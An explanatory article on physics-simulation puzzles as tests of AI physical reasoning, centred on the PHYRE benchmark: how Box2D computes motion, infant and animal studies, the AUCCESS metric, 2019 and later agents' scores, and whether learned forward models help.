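# Physics Simulation Games as Tests of Physical Reasoning in AI: PHYRE, Virtual Tools, OGRE and IntPhys

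## What physics games are and why AI is tested on them

Physics games are puzzles set in a simulated world where objects fall, roll and knock into one another. AI researchers use them to test whether a system can predict what objects will do and act on those predictions. In one puzzle from *PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019), a two-dimensional scene contains a green ball and a blue ball. The player adds one red ball, choosing its position and size, and then the simulation runs without further input. The player wins if the green ball ends up touching the blue one.

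A solver has to foresee a short chain of events. The green and red balls both start to drop, so the result depends on where each one is when they meet. If red strikes green on its left side, green goes right, but moving the red ball slightly reverses the push. A bigger ball is heavier and pushes harder, but it may also catch on a ledge that a smaller one would clear. The blue ball may have rolled away by the time green gets there. If green arrives too fast, it bounces off before the contact has lasted the required three seconds.

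Other puzzles need a less obvious idea. In an example from Meta AI's announcement of PHYRE, the player has to get the contents of one cup into a lower one, and does it by rolling a ball into the upper cup so that the cup tips off its perch.

People find these puzzles fairly easy, but in 2019 the methods that had mastered Go and StarCraft struggled with them. Some of those methods had also needed millions of practice rounds, and a robot in a kitchen could not be allowed that many mistakes. Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2018) argue in *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology* that an everyday grasp of physics should help, because it lets a learner get by on few examples and apply what it has learned in new settings. A game also gives the experimenter control. Bakhtin and colleagues limited their scenes to simple shapes affected only by gravity, collision and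 friction, and the same action always produces the same result, so a failure can't be blamed on chance or poor camera images. Whether skill in such a simple world carries over to the real one is disputed.

### What a physics engine computes

A physics engine is software that determines what happens in a physics game by calculating how simulated objects move, collide and come to rest. PHYRE uses Box2D, an engine for two-dimensional games whose author has documented its workings in detail.

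The engine divides time into short steps, typically a sixtieth of a second each, and the beginner's guide to Box2D compares the result to a flip book. In each step, the engine first applies forces. If gravity is 10 metres per second squared, as in the *Simulation* chapter of the current Box2D manual, a falling ball gains a sixth of a metre per second in every step.

Next the engine checks for contacts. Some engines move everything forward a little and list the shapes that now overlap, while others project each object's path and check where paths cross.

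Where two objects meet, the engine resolves the collision by computing an impulse, a sudden push along the line of contact. In the simplest version, for which Box2D (2024) gives the code, the rule is

$$\text{impulse} = -\,m_{\text{eff}} \times v_{\text{rel}}$$

Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the relative speed of the two surfaces, negative when they are approaching each other, and $m_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective mass, which measures how hard the pair is to push apart. Suppose a one-kilogram ball moving at 3 metres per second hits an identical ball at rest, head on. The effective mass is half a kilogram, so the impulse is 1.5 newton-seconds. The struck ball gains 1.5 metres per second and the first ball loses the same amount, so they move on together. If the material were bouncy, the impulse would be larger. The engine also prevents the total impulse from falling below zero, so a contact never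 pulls the objects together.

Finally, the engine moves each object by its new velocity times the length of the step. If two shapes still overlap, it pushes them apart, often by a fraction of the overlap at a time, because removing all of it at once can send objects flying.

This method is approximate. It has a ball that falls freely for one second covering 5.08 metres, while the exact formula gives 5. The approximation is worse for piles of objects, because settling one contact slightly upsets its neighbours. Box2D works through all the contacts several times (the older guide suggests eight rounds for velocities and three for positions) and then stops, even if the result isn't exact. It skips objects that have come to rest until something hits them. If the time steps are too coarse, a fast object can pass through a thin one between two steps, so Box2D runs extra checks to prevent the most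 common cases.

*Mind Games* (Ullman, Spelke and colleagues, 2017) contrasts the engine's method with solving the equations of motion to get the whole path at once, as a physicist would for a cannonball. The engine has no formula for where the green ball will finish, so it calculates every step along the way.

### Intuitive physics and textbook physics

Intuitive physics is the everyday, non-mathematical understanding of how objects behave. It includes knowing that a cup pushed past the edge of a table will fall and that a toy under a blanket still exists. Ullman (2026) stresses in *Intuitive Physics* that people make such predictions quickly and automatically, with no training in physics, but also that they make systematic mistakes. Physical reasoning means using knowledge of how objects behave to predict, judge or bring about an event.

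Solving textbook problems is a different skill. A student who knows the mass, the angle and the speed can pick an equation and compute a number without picturing the scene. A person can have one skill without the other. In 1980 McCloskey, Caramazza and Green showed people a drawing of a spiral tube and asked how a ball would travel after leaving it. Many, including physics students, drew a path that kept curving, though a real ball goes straight. The researchers concluded that people hold a mistaken theory of motion.

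That conclusion now looks too strong. Ullman reports that such errors largely vanish when people watch a realistic moving scene. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues suggest in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference* that diagrams and requests for explanation draw on a separate, more rule-bound mental system. If that is right, doing well on exam questions about projectiles is weak evidence that a person or an AI system can predict where a ball will roll. Physics games also leave little room for exam knowledge. In PHYRE, for example, the player sees a picture but is never given the masses or speeds.

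### Infants, apes and crows

Infants can't explain what they expect, so psychologists infer it from their gaze. In the violation-of-expectation method, an experimenter shows an infant a possible event and a closely matched impossible one, and times how long the infant looks at each. Psychologists interpret a longer look at the impossible event as a sign of surprise. The events need to match closely because infants also stare at things that are merely new or lively.

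In one version, described in Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment*, the experimenter hides a glass of water behind a board and then moves the board towards the glass. Many six-month-olds show surprise if the board keeps moving as though the glass weren't there, and by the age of one almost all children understand that hidden objects still exist.

Infants acquire this knowledge gradually, though. Ullman, Spelke and colleagues review a study in which a toy duck and a toy truck appear in turn from behind the two sides of one wide screen. When the screen is removed and only one toy is there, one-year-olds are surprised but younger infants are not. Yet four-month-olds are surprised by a missing toy if the two toys came out from behind separate screens with a gap between them. Infants apparently use an object's location to keep track of it well before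 they use what kind of thing it is. Their understanding of support also develops in stages. At first they seem to expect any contact with a base to hold an object up, and they begin to allow for the object's shape only at around twelve and a half months.

Experiments with animals mostly test physical reasoning through action. In a trap-tube task, food lies inside a clear tube with a hole in its floor, and the animal has to get the food out without moving it over the hole. In a water-level task, food floats out of reach in a narrow vessel. Bird and Emery reported in 2009 that rooks dropped stones into the water until a floating worm came within reach, and other researchers have since given versions of the task to New Caledonian crows and children.

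Bakhtin and colleagues count these studies among the forerunners of their own test, and rely especially on one by Martin-Ordas, Call and Colmenares. That 2008 study found that great apes could solve two trap problems that worked on the same principle, but showed no sign of transferring what they had learned from one to the other. An ape that has learned to push from the left can get its reward without understanding that food falls into a hole. Visalberghi and Trinca subtitled their 1989 paper on capuchin monkeys "Distinguishing between performing and understanding", and that distinction is also hard to make in every test of a machine.

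### The mental simulation hypothesis

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people predict physical events by running something like a game's physics engine in the head. On this hypothesis the mind turns a view of a scene into a rough model of solid objects, runs the model forward in short steps, and reads off the outcome. Because eyesight is imprecise and a table may get a knock, it does this several times from slightly different starting points. Smith and colleagues write the idea as

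$$s_{t+1} \sim \Phi(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the scene at one moment, $\Phi$ is the mental engine, and the sign between them means that the next scene comes from a range of possibilities. In an ordinary game engine the next scene is fixed.

In the first experiment, thirteen people looked at sixty towers of ten blocks and rated, from 1 to 7, whether each would fall. The researchers ran the same towers through a physics engine many times, adding random errors of about a fifth of a block's shorter side to each block's position and small random forces about as strong as a light tap. The model's rating was the average share of blocks that fell. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.92, compared with 0.64 for an exact simulation without the random errors or forces.

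The noise helps explain why people misjudged one tower. It was delicately balanced and would have stood, but people rated it among the least stable, and nearly every slightly altered copy of it collapses. When the researchers made some blocks ten times heavier than others, both people's ratings and the model's shifted with the weights. The spread of individual answers was consistent with people running only about three to seven simulations per judgment.

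A good fit doesn't prove that people simulate, because they might instead use heuristics, rough rules that go straight from how a scene looks to a verdict, such as "if it's tall, it'll fall". Battaglia and colleagues tested one family of heuristics, based on the heights, numbers and positions of the blocks, and it predicted people's answers less well than simulation did in every experiment. But that rules out only the combinations they tried. For the simpler question of which of two colliding objects is heavier, Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted average of fifty remembered collisions reproduces human performance. They doubt that memory could do the same for towers, because blocks can be arranged in far too many ways. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* cites newer experiments in which people relied on a quick and rather inflexible link from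 what they saw to what they did. As of July 2026, Ullman saw no strong consensus, and in several current proposals the mind switches between simulation and heuristics depending on the situation.

### Acting in a scene and judging a scene

AI researchers have adopted both the animal experimenter's approach and the infant researcher's. In an acting test, such as PHYRE, the system changes the scene and the simulation shows whether the change worked. In a judging test, the system only watches, and must judge whether an event is possible or predict what will happen next. IntPhys, for example, uses short films of possible and impossible events. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023) calls the first type interactive and the second passive, and five of the sixteen tests it surveys are interactive.

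Researchers can't measure how long a video model looks at a scene, so they use its prediction error instead. The model predicts the coming frames, and the researchers measure how much the real frames differ from the prediction. They call a large difference "surprise", a term borrowed from infant research that implies nothing about what the model feels. If a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out, the difference should grow when the ball was due to reappear.

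A system can fail the two types of test for different reasons. Acting requires search as well as prediction. By Meta AI's count, a PHYRE player has tens of millions of possible actions, so a system might predict the result of any given placement perfectly and still never find a good one. Ullman and colleagues point out that people have a similar weakness. They can judge whether an unseen magnet-like object explains a strange path if someone suggests it, but they have trouble thinking of the idea themselves. Judging requires no such search, but a system can answer correctly without understanding the event. Where a test offers one possible and one impossible film, random guessing is right half the time. The films may also contain a regularity that gives away the answer, for instance if the impossible films had more abrupt changes in them.

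### How the AI systems learn

Most systems that take these tests are neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values. Training changes these values bit by bit until the network does well on a collection of examples, the training set. Researchers then measure its performance on a test set of examples that were not in the training set. Doing well on these new examples is called generalisation. A puzzle with the ledge moved slightly to the left requires much less of it than a puzzle with a new design. The apes that mastered one trap but had to start again on the next had generalised very little.

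In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a reward when one works, and becomes more likely to choose actions that have earned rewards. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network trained to estimate how well each possible action will turn out. In the red-ball puzzle, it takes in a picture of the scene and one proposed placement of the ball, and returns a score. The player scores thousands of placements this way and tries the highest-scoring one first.

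A DQN maps a scene and an action directly to a score. Its output doesn't describe the motion in between, and in that respect it resembles the heuristics in the debate about human physical reasoning. A forward model is closer to mental simulation. It predicts the next state of a scene from the present one, and by feeding each prediction back in, a system can simulate the result of a placement before making it. The physics engine is an exact forward model of its own game. A learned forward model's accuracy is limited by its training, and small errors tend to grow because each prediction starts from the one before.

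Vision-language models are general-purpose systems that take images or video together with text and answer in text. Developers train them on huge collections of images and text, mostly unrelated to any particular game, and researchers often test them zero-shot, meaning without training, examples or practice on the task. The model has to read the rules, identify the objects in the picture and answer in words or coordinates, so it can fail a puzzle by misreading a position even when it correctly describes how an object would fall.

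## PHYRE: solving two-dimensional puzzles in few attempts

PHYRE, short for "physical reasoning", is a collection of 5,000 red-ball puzzles. Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory released it in 2019 as a benchmark, a standard test on which research groups can compare their systems. They included fixed rules for splitting the puzzles into training and test sets, and the scores of five fairly simple agents (programs that play the game) for others to beat. The benchmark measures how well an agent solves puzzles it has never seen and how many attempts it needs.

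### The rules of a puzzle

A PHYRE scene contains balls and straight bars, including upright sticks and jars built from bars. Nothing bends or breaks. Static bodies stay in place when hit, while dynamic bodies fall, roll and bounce off one another. Gravity is constant, there is a little friction, and the motion is deterministic.

Each puzzle's goal specifies two bodies and a relation between them. In every puzzle so far, the bodies must touch for at least three seconds, though Bakhtin and colleagues allowed for other relations.

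The agent sees the scene as a grid of 256 by 256 cells, each in one of seven colours. The green body has to touch a target, which is blue if it can move and purple if it can't. Other bodies are grey if they can move and black if they are fixed. Red marks whatever the agent adds, and the seventh colour is the background. The colours show the goal, so the agent needs no written instructions. It doesn't get exact positions, speeds or masses, because a person couldn't read those off the scene either.

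The agent then acts once, by adding one or two red balls to the scene. If a ball would overlap another body or stick out of the scene, the simulator rejects the placement and doesn't count it as an attempt. Otherwise the simulation runs until the goal is met or time runs out, and the agent can't intervene. The agent then receives a yes-or-no reward, so it gets the same reward whether a green ball just misses its target or never moves. It may also look at images from the simulation, which could contain much more information than the reward. The scene then resets for another attempt, up to a limit of 100 in the 2019 experiments.

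One reason for allowing only one action, as Bakhtin and colleagues point out in their announcement, is that it keeps the physics separate from the credit-assignment problem. In a long game, a player that loses may not be able to tell which of its many moves caused the loss.

### Tiers, templates and splits

The puzzles come in two tiers. In the one-ball tier, PHYRE-B, the agent chooses the ball's horizontal position, vertical position and radius. In the two-ball tier, PHYRE-2B, it chooses these three values for each ball. Each tier has 25 task templates, and each template generates 100 puzzles with the same goal and general layout but different positions, sizes and angles.

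Bakhtin and colleagues used random sampling to make sure that each of the 5,000 puzzles had a solution. They counted a placement only if it was stable, meaning it still worked when shifted half a pixel in any of eight directions. A one-ball puzzle passed if more than roughly one in 100,000 random placements was a stable solution, and for two balls the threshold was one in a million. They also tried to avoid templates with a "master solution", a single placement that solves nearly every variant, though they accept that puzzles with the same layout will inevitably share some solutions.

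In the within-template test, an agent trains on some variants of each template and then plays the remaining variants. In the cross-template test, it plays only templates that were absent from its training. For the one-ball puzzles, it trains on 20 of the 25 templates and is tested on the other five (Parés-Morlans, Yi and colleagues, *Causal-PIK*, 2025). Bakhtin and colleagues fixed ten splits for each test, so that everyone reports an average over the same ten.

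PHYRE limits the number of attempts only on the test puzzles, which are new to the agent. During training, the agent can use the simulator without limit, but it isn't given the solutions.

The paper contradicts itself on which tier is harder. One sentence describes the one-ball puzzles as harder on average "because the action space in that tier has more degrees of freedom". The two names seem to have been swapped by mistake, since the two-ball tier is the one with six numbers to choose. The paper's results also suggest that the two-ball tier is harder. On the cross-template puzzles, an agent that guesses at random solves 6.8% of the one-ball puzzles within ten attempts and 2.2% of the two-ball ones. The designers also required that fewer than half the puzzles in any two-ball template have a one-ball solution. *Author Response for PHYRE*, the reply to the paper's reviewers, adds that the two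 balls have to act together and that a two-ball solution involves more objects and collisions.

### How AUCCESS is calculated

A plain success rate would depend on how many attempts the researchers happened to allow. Bakhtin and colleagues instead record the whole curve. For each number of attempts $k$ from 1 to 100, $s_k$ is the percentage of test puzzles that the agent has solved by its $k$-th attempt. The curve can only rise or stay level. AUCCESS is a weighted average of these hundred percentages:

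$$\text{AUCCESS} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100} w_k\, s_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{100} w_k}, \qquad w_k = \log(k+1) - \log(k)$$

The weights shrink quickly. In their sum, all the $\log$ terms cancel except $\log(101) - \log(1)$, which is 4.615 in natural logarithms. (Any other base gives the same final score.) The first weight is $\log 2$, or 0.693, so the first attempt makes up 15% of the total. The second makes up about 9%, the tenth 2%, and the hundredth 0.2%.

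The same cancellation gives the value of a single puzzle. One that the agent solves on attempt $m$ counts as solved at $m$ and at every later point on the curve, so out of a possible 1 it contributes

$$\frac{\log(101) - \log(m)}{\log(101)} = 1 - \frac{\log(m)}{\log(101)}$$

An unsolved puzzle contributes nothing. AUCCESS is the average of these contributions, multiplied by 100.

An agent that solves every puzzle on its tenth attempt scores about 50, because $\log(10)$ is 2.303 and $1 - 2.303/4.615$ is 0.501. An agent that always succeeded on the second attempt would score 85, and one that always succeeded on the eleventh would score 48.

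Now take an agent that solves 40% of the puzzles on the first attempt, has solved 60% from the tenth attempt on, and reaches 80% only at the hundredth. Attempts 1 to 9 carry 49.9% of the weight, attempts 10 to 99 carry another 49.9%, and attempt 100 carries the remaining 0.2%. The score is

$$0.499 \times 40 + 0.499 \times 60 + 0.002 \times 80 \approx 50$$

These two agents have the same AUCCESS but behave very differently. The first is slow but solves every puzzle, while the second often succeeds immediately and leaves a fifth of the puzzles unsolved. A reader needs the success curve, or at least a point or two on it, to tell them apart.

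Bakhtin and colleagues say that an agent needing more than ten attempts can't score above 50, which is true if it needs more than ten on every puzzle. Melnik and colleagues apply this limit to the average number of attempts, which is too strong because an agent that solves 60% of puzzles on the first attempt and the rest on the hundredth averages about 41 attempts and scores 60.

### How the 2019 agents choose a placement

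Of the five agents, those that use a picture of the scene use only the one from before anything moves. All but the random agent rank a fixed list of 10,000 candidate placements and try them in order, moving to the next after each failure.

The random agent does no training and picks placements by chance. It shows how far luck alone goes.

During training, the memorising agent runs each of its 10,000 placements on the training puzzles in the simulator and records the share of puzzles that each one solves. At test time it tries the placements in order, from the highest share to the lowest. On new templates it uses one list for all puzzles and ignores the picture. On familiar templates it has extra help, because the researchers tell it which template each puzzle comes from and it keeps a separate list for each template.

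The DQN is the only one of the three that takes an image of the scene as input. It processes the image and the proposed placement in separate parts of the network, then combines the results to score the placement. Bakhtin and colleagues trained it on 100,000 simulated placements per puzzle. Successes are rare in such data (only 0.3% of random two-ball placements work), so a network could do well in training by predicting failure every time. To prevent this, they trained it on equal numbers of successes and failures, which made a large difference, especially with two balls.

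When one of the DQN's placements fails, it tries the next on its list without using the images that show where the balls went. A person who sees the red ball pass just to the left of its target will move it to the right on the next attempt, but this DQN can't make that correction. Because it tends to give similar scores to neighbouring placements, it may even use several attempts on near-copies of one that has already failed. For this reason, ranking more than a certain number of candidates brought no further gain and sometimes lowered the score.

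The remaining two agents are versions of the memorising agent and the DQN with online updating, so they keep learning during the test. After each test puzzle, solved or not, the online DQN updates its network using the results of its attempts, then uses the updated network on the next one. It still doesn't revise its plan between attempts at the same puzzle.

### The scores in 2019

The table gives the average AUCCESS over the ten splits, from Bakhtin and colleagues.

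| Agent | One ball, within templates | One ball, across templates | Two balls, within templates | Two balls, across templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.7 | 13.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Memorising | 2.4 | 18.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Memorising, online | – | 22.8 | – | 4.9 |
| DQN | 77.6 | 36.8 | 67.8 | 23.2 |
| DQN, online | – | 56.2 | – | 39.6 |

The dashes are there because both agents did best on familiar templates with online updating switched off, which makes them identical to the ordinary versions.

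The DQN scored 77.6 on familiar one-ball templates, the same score an agent would get by solving every puzzle on about its third attempt. It scored 36.8 on new one-ball templates, equivalent to solving every puzzle on about the eighteenth attempt. Within ten attempts, it solved 81.4% of the puzzles from familiar templates and 34.5% of those from new ones.

In the table, the memorising agent scored 2.4 on familiar one-ball templates, far below the random agent's 13.7. This is odd, because the memorising agent knew the template and had a list of what had worked there before, and trying past successes first should not be worse than guessing. The paper offers no explanation. The agent scored between 2.0 and 2.9 in all ten splits, so the result isn't bad luck in one of them, and there may be an error somewhere. A memorising agent is a natural check on whether the templates have master solutions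 after all, but these figures are hard to rely on for that.

Later agents improved mainly on the within-template scores. In the work that Melnik and colleagues surveyed at the end of 2023, the best later scores on the one-ball tier were 86 on familiar templates and 56 on new ones. The score on new templates was well above the ordinary DQN's but only level with the online version's. Only one later group had tried the two-ball tier, and its agent scored 77 within templates and 24 across them, below the online DQN's 39.6 across templates. General-purpose vision-language models, which get no PHYRE training, did worse. The best one in *DeepPHY* (2025) solved 23.1% of its puzzles within ten attempts.

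### Why new templates are so much harder

The DQN's score drops by 41 points on one-ball puzzles and 45 on two-ball puzzles when the templates are new. The drop occurs because the DQN ranks working placements too low, not because it lacks good candidates. Bakhtin and colleagues calculated that an ideal agent, which always ranks a working placement first, could solve every one-ball puzzle and 95% of the two-ball puzzles by ranking fewer than 100,000 candidates.

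Part of the reason is that solutions have to be precise. *Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning* (Girdhar, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a small red ball fails to knock the green ball off a platform and a larger one succeeds. The larger ball also fails if it is placed slightly further left. A rough idea such as "push the green ball off the ledge" is not enough, because few of the many placements that fit it succeed.

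On a familiar template, the DQN can get this precision from its training data. It has trained on the same ledge and the same two balls in many slightly different positions, with 100,000 outcomes for each, and a new variant lies somewhere between those. It can estimate where the successful region will be without representing why the ball goes where it does. On a new template, it has no similar examples to estimate from. For the cross-template test, the DQN can train on 2,000 puzzles and some 200 million simulated placements, but these cover only 20 templates.

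The within-template score alone is weak evidence of physical reasoning, because an agent could score well either by understanding collisions or by learning which placements go with which layouts. The cross-template score separates the two better. On that test, the DQN beat the random agent in all ten splits on both tiers, and on one-ball puzzles it scored about twice as much as the memorising agent, which ignores the picture. The DQN must therefore have learned something from the scenes that carries over to new ones, but the scores don't show whether it learned some physics or a habit that happens to work in many designs, such as dropping the ball close to the green one.

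Online updating recovers 19 of the 41 points on one-ball puzzles and 16 of the 45 on two-ball puzzles. But it also changes what the test measures, because each unseen template supplies up to a hundred test puzzles and is no longer new to the online DQN after it has played several of them. The score of 56.2 therefore averages results on puzzles from unfamiliar templates with results on puzzles similar to ones the agent has just practised on. To save computing time, Bakhtin and colleagues also let the online agents learn from up to 100 attempts at each puzzle, even when calculating how many they solve within ten. An agent that stopped after ten attempts would have had less to learn from. The score of 36.8 is fairer for comparison with people or with later systems that meet each design once.

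Even that figure depends heavily on which five templates are in the test. Across the ten one-ball splits, the DQN's score ranged from 19 to 46, while on familiar templates it stayed between 76 and 80. The random agent's cross-template score ranged from 4 to 23, so some sets of five are easier than others. Because of this variation, Bakhtin and colleagues compare agents split by split, with a statistical test for paired results. A difference of a few points between two agents' averages may not be reliable.

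### The reviewers' objections

The paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019) are favourable but raise several doubts. One reviewer thought the scenes too plain and asked for varied shapes, textures and lighting, arguing that real surfaces give clues to an object's physical properties and that even people might do worse without them. Another found "physical reasoning" too broad a label and wanted to know which aspects of it each template tested. Both asked for stronger baselines, the simple agents against which later work is compared. According to NeurIPS's summary of the discussion, two reviewers placed the paper slightly below the bar for acceptance, though all the reviewers were content to see it accepted.

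Bakhtin and colleagues kept the scenes simple on purpose, aiming to "develop the simplest benchmark that today's learning algorithms cannot solve well". They couldn't say whether methods that succeed in PHYRE would work elsewhere, and argued that nobody can know this about a new benchmark in advance. Melnik and colleagues later judged the simplicity to be PHYRE's main contribution, because it lets researchers study prediction and reasoning without also building elaborate systems for vision, exploration or language. This seems right, at least about the simple pictures. An agent that handles PHYRE may still be unable to recognise a real cup on a real table, but other tests measure that separate ability.

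The complaint about unlabelled skills is harder to dismiss. If training templates involve toppling and a test template involves rolling, failure on the test may only mean that the agent never had a chance to learn about rolling. The reviewer said this makes cross-template results difficult to interpret. Bakhtin and colleagues replied that they had deliberately avoided starting from a list of skills because it would have limited the puzzles they could invent. They also doubted that labels would mean much, since an agent may solve a "toppling" puzzle another way or by exploiting a flaw the designers missed. As an example, they cited CLEVR, a test in which systems answer questions about pictures of simple objects. Its designers built each question from defined reasoning steps, but some models seem to have found shortcuts that skip them.

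That warning about labels is fair, but it also applies to PHYRE. Without labels, we can't tell from a score of 36.8 whether an agent is moderately good at everything or good at some kinds of event and very bad at others.

### How well people do

The reviewers' third suggestion was to measure human performance, but the 2019 paper reports no human scores. The announcement of PHYRE described the puzzles as "relatively easy for humans" without giving a figure. When a reviewer asked whether such plain scenes give people enough information, the researchers cited their own experience of playing the puzzles and similar commercial games.

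Parés-Morlans and colleagues measured human performance in 2025. They gave 50 people recruited online one variant of each of the 25 one-ball puzzles, in random order, with at most ten attempts per puzzle. Before the test, participants could experiment in a practice area, and they solved one simple puzzle. They spent an average of 1.7 minutes on each test puzzle and scored an AUCCESS of 36.6. The researchers report that people found the puzzles challenging, which doesn't fit well with the description of them as "relatively easy".

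The human score of 36.6 isn't directly comparable to the DQN's 36.8, because the human score averages only the first ten points of the success curve and the DQN's averages a hundred. Since the curve never falls, people would have scored at least 36.6 with a hundred attempts, and probably a good deal more. For example, the program that Parés-Morlans and colleagues built scored 24.8 under the ten-attempt limit and 41.6 under the longer one. The DQN had solved 34.5% of new one-ball puzzles by its tenth attempt, so its score on the human scale would be at most 34.5. People therefore did better on average than the ordinary DQN, after one practice puzzle and a lifetime of experience with real objects. How much better is unclear, because the two didn't play exactly the same set of variants.

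### Predicting motion without borrowing the simulator

The reviewers asked for stronger baselines, mainly agents with a forward model. Bakhtin and colleagues agreed that this was a promising direction. They recommended adding a learned forward model to the DQN and using the images from failed attempts to correct the next attempt.

But PHYRE's rules forbid an agent from making predictions by privately running the real simulator. On average, random guessing solves a one-ball puzzle within 10,000 attempts. A program with no learning could make those guesses in secret and submit only the one that succeeded. Since the motion is deterministic, the placement would work again, and the program would score close to 100, but the score would reflect only the speed of its computer.

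Bakhtin and colleagues describe this as "violating the spirit of the benchmark". They also discourage milder versions, in which researchers hand-code PHYRE's particular rules into an agent and leave the rest to learning. The official PHYRE package hides the details of the simulation during the benchmark but offers direct access to the physics engine for other purposes, so the software can't enforce the rule. Researchers have to follow it voluntarily and disclose what their agents contain. The boundary is also unclear. The program by Parés-Morlans and colleagues runs a noisy simulation of its five best candidates before each official attempt, on the grounds that people also imagine the result of an action before trying it.

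PHYRE's rules allow an agent to learn its own forward model, but in 2019 such a model was difficult to build. Bakhtin and colleagues had tried one based on a neural network for images. It gave no reasonable predictions more than a second ahead, and the winning contact alone has to last three seconds, so they abandoned it.

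## Later PHYRE agents: does predicting motion help?

Within a year of PHYRE's release, two groups had built forward models good enough to use in an agent. Such a model need not match the simulator exactly, because a rough forecast of where the balls will go could be enough to rank placements better. Most of the work on this idea dates from 2020 to 2022, but no specialised agent since then appears to have scored higher. Agents that predicted motion did somewhat better than the DQN on familiar templates, but it is doubtful that the prediction itself helped on new ones.

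### Forecasting the scene second by second

Girdhar and colleagues' 2020 agent has three parts. A forward model takes the opening picture, with the red ball already in place, and predicts the next ten seconds, one second at a time. A classifier, a network trained to sort inputs into categories, then uses the opening and predicted pictures to estimate how likely the placement is to solve the puzzle. A simple search repeats this for 1,000 random placements, and the agent tries them from most to least promising.

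Girdhar and colleagues compared several forward models. Those that tracked separate objects forecast the scene more accurately, but the best agent used one that predicted the whole picture pixel by pixel. The researchers suggest this is because contact between two bodies is easier to detect in a picture than in a list of coordinates, and because they could train the pixel model and the classifier together as a single network.

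This agent scored an AUCCESS of 80.0 within templates and 40.3 across them. A version that skips the forecast and gives the classifier only the opening picture scored 76.7 and 40.7. Forecasting therefore added about three points on familiar templates and nothing on new ones. Both versions beat the 2019 DQN's 36.8 on new templates, so that gain must come from something other than forecasting.

On familiar templates, forecasting made little difference in puzzles with a few objects and helped more as the number of objects rose (correlation 0.6). The researchers also used PHYRE's real simulator as the forward model, only as a diagnostic. With about ten seconds of true motion, the classifiers were nearly perfect on familiar templates, so the weak part of the agent was the forecast, at least on those templates.

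### Following each object

In *Learning Long-term Visual Dynamics with Region Proposal Interaction Networks*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2020) designed a forward model that keeps a separate description of each moving object. An image network first turns the opening picture into a grid of features, numbers that describe what is at each place. The model then takes a box around each moving object as input and extracts the features inside it. Each feature draws on a wide area of the picture, so a ball's features also carry information about the ledge beside it.

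Next the model works out how the objects affect one another. For object $i$, with features $x_i$, it computes

$$e_i = f_A\Big(f_O(x_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} f_R(x_i, x_j)\Big)$$

where $f_O$ covers what the object does by itself, $f_R$ covers the influence of one other object on it, and $f_A$ turns the total into a single effect. All three are small networks that learn from examples. From $e_i$ and $x_i$ the model predicts the object's features at the next step, along with its new box and outline, and then repeats the process. To play PHYRE, it runs for ten steps, and a classifier scores the placement using the features from four of them. The agent ranks 10,000 placements in this way.

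The surroundings in each cut-out matter a great deal. An otherwise identical model given only a cropped image of each object had a prediction error forty times larger on PHYRE.

The full agent scored 85.2 within templates and 42.2 across them, about eight and five points above the DQN. Some of that gain may come from the object boxes and outlines, which the DQN was not given. The forecasts also worsened quickly. The average squared error in an object's position rose from 0.00131 over the five steps that the model had trained on to 0.01110 over the next five, so the typical distance error roughly tripled.

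### How half a pixel becomes a miss

Collisions magnify small errors. Suppose four balls, each 10 pixels across, lie in a straight line, with no gravity or friction. Ball A is about to hit ball B, B should travel 50 pixels and hit C, and C should travel another 50 pixels and touch the target, D. The forward model predicts that every hit will be head on, but in the simulator A is half a pixel to one side when it reaches B.

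A struck ball leaves along the line joining the two balls' centres. Balls of this size touch when their centres are 10 pixels apart, so a hit half a pixel off centre tilts that line by one part in twenty, and after 50 pixels B is 2.5 pixels off course. B therefore hits C 2.5 pixels off centre, which tilts the next line by one part in four. After another 50 pixels, C is 12.5 pixels off course, too far to touch D. The forecast, wrong by half a pixel at the start, therefore predicted success for a placement that fails.

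For small offsets, the error after $n$ collisions is roughly

$$\text{error}_n \approx \text{error}_0 \times \left(\frac{L}{d}\right)^n$$

where $L$ is the distance travelled between collisions and $d$ is the diameter of a ball. Here each collision multiplies the error by five. Not all placements are this delicate, since every PHYRE puzzle has at least one stable solution. But a learned model also adds a fresh error at every step, and it can just as easily predict a miss for a placement that works, which the agent then ranks too low.

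Girdhar and colleagues trained a forward model on a single template and gave it three slightly different placements, only some of which solved the puzzle. The predicted motion looked realistic each time, but it didn't capture the small differences that decided the result.

### Judging from the opening picture alone

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning*, questioned whether an agent needs the forecast at all. They compare two ways of estimating the outcome $y$ from the opening scene $X_0$, which includes the red ball. An agent that learns from "intuition" goes straight from scene to outcome:

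$$P(y \mid X_0) = f(X_0)$$

An agent that learns from dynamics first predicts the motion $D$ and then judges the outcome from that:

$$D = g(X_0), \qquad P(y \mid X_0) = f(D)$$

The 2019 DQN already worked by intuition in this sense, so the new element was a stronger image classifier. Li and colleagues used a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and learns how the patches relate to one another. After it had been trained on another image task, they trained it further on PHYRE scenes with the red ball in place, half of them successes and half failures. Each scene was labeled only with whether the placement had worked.

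The image classifier, which never predicts motion, scored 84.2 within templates and 56.3 across them. In the same comparison, the region proposal interaction network scored 85.5 and 50.9, so the classifier was about level on familiar templates and five points ahead on new ones. Two other image classifiers gave similar results.

Li and colleagues list cross-template scores of 50.9 for the region proposal network and 52.6 for the agent by Girdhar and colleagues, but those agents average 42.2 and 40.3 over the ten official splits. The most likely explanation is that the comparison uses fewer or easier splits, since the choice of test templates can shift a score by more than twenty points. The classifier's lead over the other two agents may well be real, but its score of 56.3 isn't directly comparable with the ten-split average of 42.2.

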